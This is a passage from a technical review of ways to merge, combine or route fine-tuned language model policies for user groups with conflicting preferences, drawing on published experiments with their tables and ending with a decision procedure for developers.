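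The choice of mixture seems to matter little. Xie and colleagues tried eight other mixing matrices for combining three rewards on the question-answering task, and all eight ranked above rewarded soups. The merging weights matter more. When they merged the mixed policies using the group weights directly, without inverting the matrix, the result was worse than rewarded soups for the pair of factuality and completeness and only slightly better for the other two pairs.

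Easier merging may not explain the whole gain, for two reasons. First, Xie and colleagues extrapolate the finished merge away from the starting model by 10% to 50%, choosing the amount on validation data. This improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they apparently didn't do the same for rewarded soups. Second, some of the specialists may have been poorly trained. The policy rewarded only for factuality drifted quickly from its starting point and hit the limit that ends training early, and a policy trained on a mixture scored higher even on factuality. A rewarded soup made from steadier training runs might close part of the gap.

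The rewards were also not directly opposed. Completeness and relevance are the pair most like our two groups, since a complete answer tends to include material the reader didn't ask for. That pair showed the smallest proportional gain, about 5%, although hypervolumes for different pairs aren't strictly comparable. All the evaluations used reward models and GPT-4, so there is no evidence yet that people on either side prefer the results.

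### Merging neighbours instead of opposites

The first merging weight in Bone Soups can also be written as λ₁ = (μ₁ − 0.4)/0.2, the fraction of the way the target lies from the policy trained at 0.4 to the one trained at 0.6. Tsoi and Dönmez use the same rule in their coverage study of helpfulness and harmlessness, described in the first section, but they train more policies so that every target falls between two neighbours and no merging weight is negative.

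Their six policies had weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the five targets were the midpoints between neighboring weights. The table compares each merge with a policy trained directly at that weight. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, where lower is better.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness: direct | Helpfulness: merge | Harm: direct | Harm: merge |
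|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

Averaged over both scores, the merged policies differed from directly trained ones by 1.14 points. Using the nearest trained policy unchanged gave a difference of 1.69 points, or 2.40 when only three policies were available. These averages exclude the target of 0.5, where the smaller set already contains the right policy. For comparison, helpfulness varied by about 11 points across the six policies and harm by about 16.

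The comparison disadvantages the nearest-policy method because every target was exactly halfway between two trained policies. On helpfulness alone, the method still did slightly better than merging, with a gap of 1.06 compared with 1.11.

The largest helpfulness gap between merging and direct training was at a weight of 0.9, where the merged policy scored 2.06 points higher. That looks more like a problem with the direct run than with the merge, because the policy trained at 0.8 was both more helpful (5.80) and less harmful (11.76) than the one trained at 0.9. At weights of 0.1 and 0.7, a neighbouring policy also beat the directly trained one on both scores. With only one training run per weight, some of the gaps probably reflect luck in the direct runs. A gap also doesn't always mean the merge is worse, since the merge at 0.3 scored better than direct training on both measures.

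The merging formula averages the LoRA factor matrices separately, which normally adds an error. All the runs seem to have used the same training seed, which may have kept the factors similar and the error small, but an exact merge could give somewhat different results.

Tsoi and Dönmez never merged the two extreme policies for comparison, so their study doesn't show that neighbours merge better than opposites. The case for neighbours rests on the shorter distance between their weights. Merging neighbours also takes a lot of compute to produce a single policy. A developer who already knows the group weights can train one policy at those weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez recommend this whenever the exact behaviour matters. Neighbours are more useful when the group weights will keep changing.

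### Scaling the merge by layer

It takes less compute to leave the training unchanged and adjust how strongly each layer of the merged update is applied. *LiNeS* (Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a network's early layers hold general features and its later layers more specialised ones. In fine-tuned image classifiers, shrinking the early layers' updates kept 99.8% of the accuracy on the trained task and restored nearly all of the base model's accuracy on other tasks.

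They also tried layer scaling on rewarded soups. They trained two Llama-2-7B policies to summarise Reddit posts, one for general preference and one for faithfulness, and multiplied the merged update in layer ℓ of L by

1 + (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1).

The first layer's update stays the same, and the last layer's update doubles. This produced a better front than ordinary rewarded soups at every weighting.

This setting enlarges the update by half on average, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with enlarging every layer's update by half. They did test a uniform scale when merging 70 image classifiers. Tuning that scale raised accuracy from 79.99% to 80.17%, and layer scaling raised it to 80.47%, so more than a third of the gain came from scale alone.

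Like uniform scaling, layer scaling can't restore what an equal merge has cancelled. It strengthens only the shared part. That may be useful, but the developer should check the answers for repetition, which larger updates can cause.

### Combining predictions while the model writes

Instead of averaging weights, a developer can run both policies and combine their scores for each next token. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, do this with a set of policies trained on different preferences. If ℓ₀ is the base model's logit for a token and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are those of two policies, the combined logit is

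(1 − λ₁ − λ₂)ℓ₀ + λ₁ℓ₁ + λ₂ℓ₂.

The name refers to a theoretical claim about the base model's internal features. If every reward is a linear function of those features, and the model depends only on a limited stretch of recent text, then the ideal changes to the logits are also linear in the features. A new user's ideal policy can then be written as a combination of existing policies, if there are enough varied ones. Chow and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the ideal policy that shrinks to zero in that case, but they acknowledge that their bound on the lost reward does not.

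They tested the method with Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters, learning the weights λ from each simulated user's feedback. They compared each result with a policy trained with RLHF for that user alone.

| Task | Policies trained in advance | Share of the individually trained policy's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses on which preferences conflict | 30 | 83% |
| Prompts for image generation | 32 | 88% |
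| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% |

The method also beat Personalized Soups, even after Chow and colleagues tuned that baseline's merging weights. They conclude that combining policies in this representation works better than averaging parameters.

For our two groups, the results are more informative about personalisation than about compromise. The sleep-coaching policies covered high, medium and low levels of five personality traits, so some were opposites. But the method fitted its weights to one user at a time, so it could favour whichever side that user preferred and never had to satisfy two opposed users with the same weights. It also needed many policies, and performance on sleep coaching fell sharply with fewer than 13.

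Combining the policies' predictions avoids the damage caused by averaging their weights, but the answers can still contradict themselves. With λ₁ = λ₂ = ½, the formula gives the geometric mean from the napping example, where about 20% of the answers did so. This happens because each policy scores a token as if it would generate the rest of the answer itself.

The evidence on whether combining predictions beats averaging weights is mixed. Rame and colleagues found that combining predictions worked better for image captions. Xie and colleagues compared rewarded soups with the method from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, which also combines predictions. The hypervolumes were almost the same: 1.06 and 1.08 for helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.12 and 1.09 for helpfulness and humour, and 0.61 and 0.62 for summaries. Running two policies also takes roughly twice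 the computation for every token.

### Sending each user to a group policy

The most direct way to avoid interference is to keep the group policies separate and choose one for each user. This also removes the preference conflict, since no policy has to serve both groups.

Keeping separate policies takes little storage with LoRA. Each adapter in the coverage study has about 67 million parameters, roughly 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model, and only one has to run for each answer. Testing is a bigger burden, because the developer must check every policy for accuracy, safety and broken text, and repeat the checks after every update.

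The harder requirement is knowing which group the user belongs to. In the earlier table, each group scored 90 with its own policy and 20 with the other's. If the system picks the right policy with probability p, the average score is

20 + 70p.

This exceeds joint training's 65 only if p is above 64%. The average also doesn't show how errors are distributed across users. A user whom the system keeps placing in the wrong group gets 20 every time.

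For the plain and expert groups, the simplest solution is to ask users what they prefer. Xie and colleagues give the example of Bing Copilot, which let users choose between modes such as "More Balanced" and "More Creative". With a setting like this, the developer doesn't have to guess a person's preference from their age or job.

#### Experts chosen by demographics

Guessing from demographics can work when they predict the preference. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model with a shared text encoder and several small expert networks. A gate selects two or three experts based on the text and a description of the annotator, and the experts' combined output predicts that annotator's rating.

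On a large set of toxicity ratings, where annotators often disagreed, the model was more accurate than the models it was compared with for every demographic group. On a set of safety ratings, where demographics had little influence, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. A separate expert for each group is therefore worth the added complexity only if group membership helps predict what a person wants.

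In four of the five data sets, 85% to 92% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so the model had usually already learned something about the annotator whose ratings it was predicting. A chatbot has no such history for a new user. The model also predicts ratings rather than generating text, so its results are only indirect evidence for a chatbot with an expert network for each group.

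#### Differences within a group

A group policy can also fail members of its own group. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating people with the same demographic profile as alike misses real variation. Its system describes demographic groups to an ordinary language model, has the model write several perspectives for each group, and averages the answers based on those perspectives.

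Modular Pluralism, an older system, uses a separate model fine-tuned on each community's writing. The new system's estimates of public opinion were 8% to 26% closer to the real distributions than Modular Pluralism's, across four language models and survey questions from 131 countries. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population size.

The task was to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which is very different from writing an answer that an expert would like. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer should try describing the group in a prompt before maintaining a separate policy for it. Sun and colleagues' personality experiments support this, since a description in the prompt worked better than any of their merges.

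#### No common answer

With separate policies, two people can ask the same question and get different answers. Hardly anyone will mind if one explanation of sleep is short and the other is technical, but opposite advice on whether to nap would be more awkward for a couple. A public health service may need to give everyone the same recommendation even though its users disagree, in which case only the wording can vary by group.

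### Choosing a route

The routes differ in what they cost a developer with two groups:

| Route | Policies to train | Policies to run per answer | Must know the user's group? | Same policy for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear merge | 2, separately | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone Soups | 2, each with both rewards | 1 | No | Yes |
| Merging neighbours | Several, each with both rewards | 1 | No | Yes |
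| Joint training | 1 for each weighting | 1 | No | Yes |
| Combining predictions with fixed weights | 2, separately | 2 | No | Yes |
| Routing | 2, separately | 1 | Yes | No |

No experiment compares all of these on groups with opposed preferences, so the following procedure combines findings from easier cases with judgment.

1. If the conflict rate between the groups is no higher than the rate inside each group, train a single policy on everyone's data. The HelpSteer results support this, because objectives with little conflict improved together. The UltraFeedback results are a warning to check for repetition before trusting the scores.

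2. If the groups do disagree, decide whether everyone must have the same policy. No experiment can settle this, because it depends on the subject and on what the users would accept. Where answers may differ, let users state their preference and pass it to one model in the prompt. Move to separate group policies if that model doesn't follow the preference well enough.

3. Where one policy must serve both groups, train the two group policies and make sure that each writes good text and satisfies its own group. Make an exact linear merge, tune its weights on validation prompts, and train one joint policy at the intended group weights for comparison. Starting with a linear merge has reasonable support, since the evidence so far gives no reason to expect TIES or DARE to do better with two opposed policies.

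4. Keep the merge if both groups prefer it to the base model, it scores close to the joint policy for each, and it produces no more broken answers than the policies that went into it. The developer has to judge how close is close enough. If the answers loop, try a smaller update before giving up on the merge.

5. If the joint policy is clearly better for both groups, use the joint policy, which is already trained. More work on merging makes sense only if the group weights are likely to change. In that case, train the policies on mixed rewards as in Bone Soups, or train at several weightings and merge neighbours. Both have worked for objectives in mild tension, and their use for directly opposed groups is an extrapolation.

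6. If one group finds even the joint policy unacceptable, repeat the joint training with another seed to rule out a bad run. If nothing changes, the remaining loss is probably preference conflict. The developer can then return to separate policies or decide which group should give way. Tsoi and Dönmez would leave the choice of trade-offs to the people affected. In the earlier table, joint training gives each group 65, while a router that is right 90% of the time gives them 83 on average.
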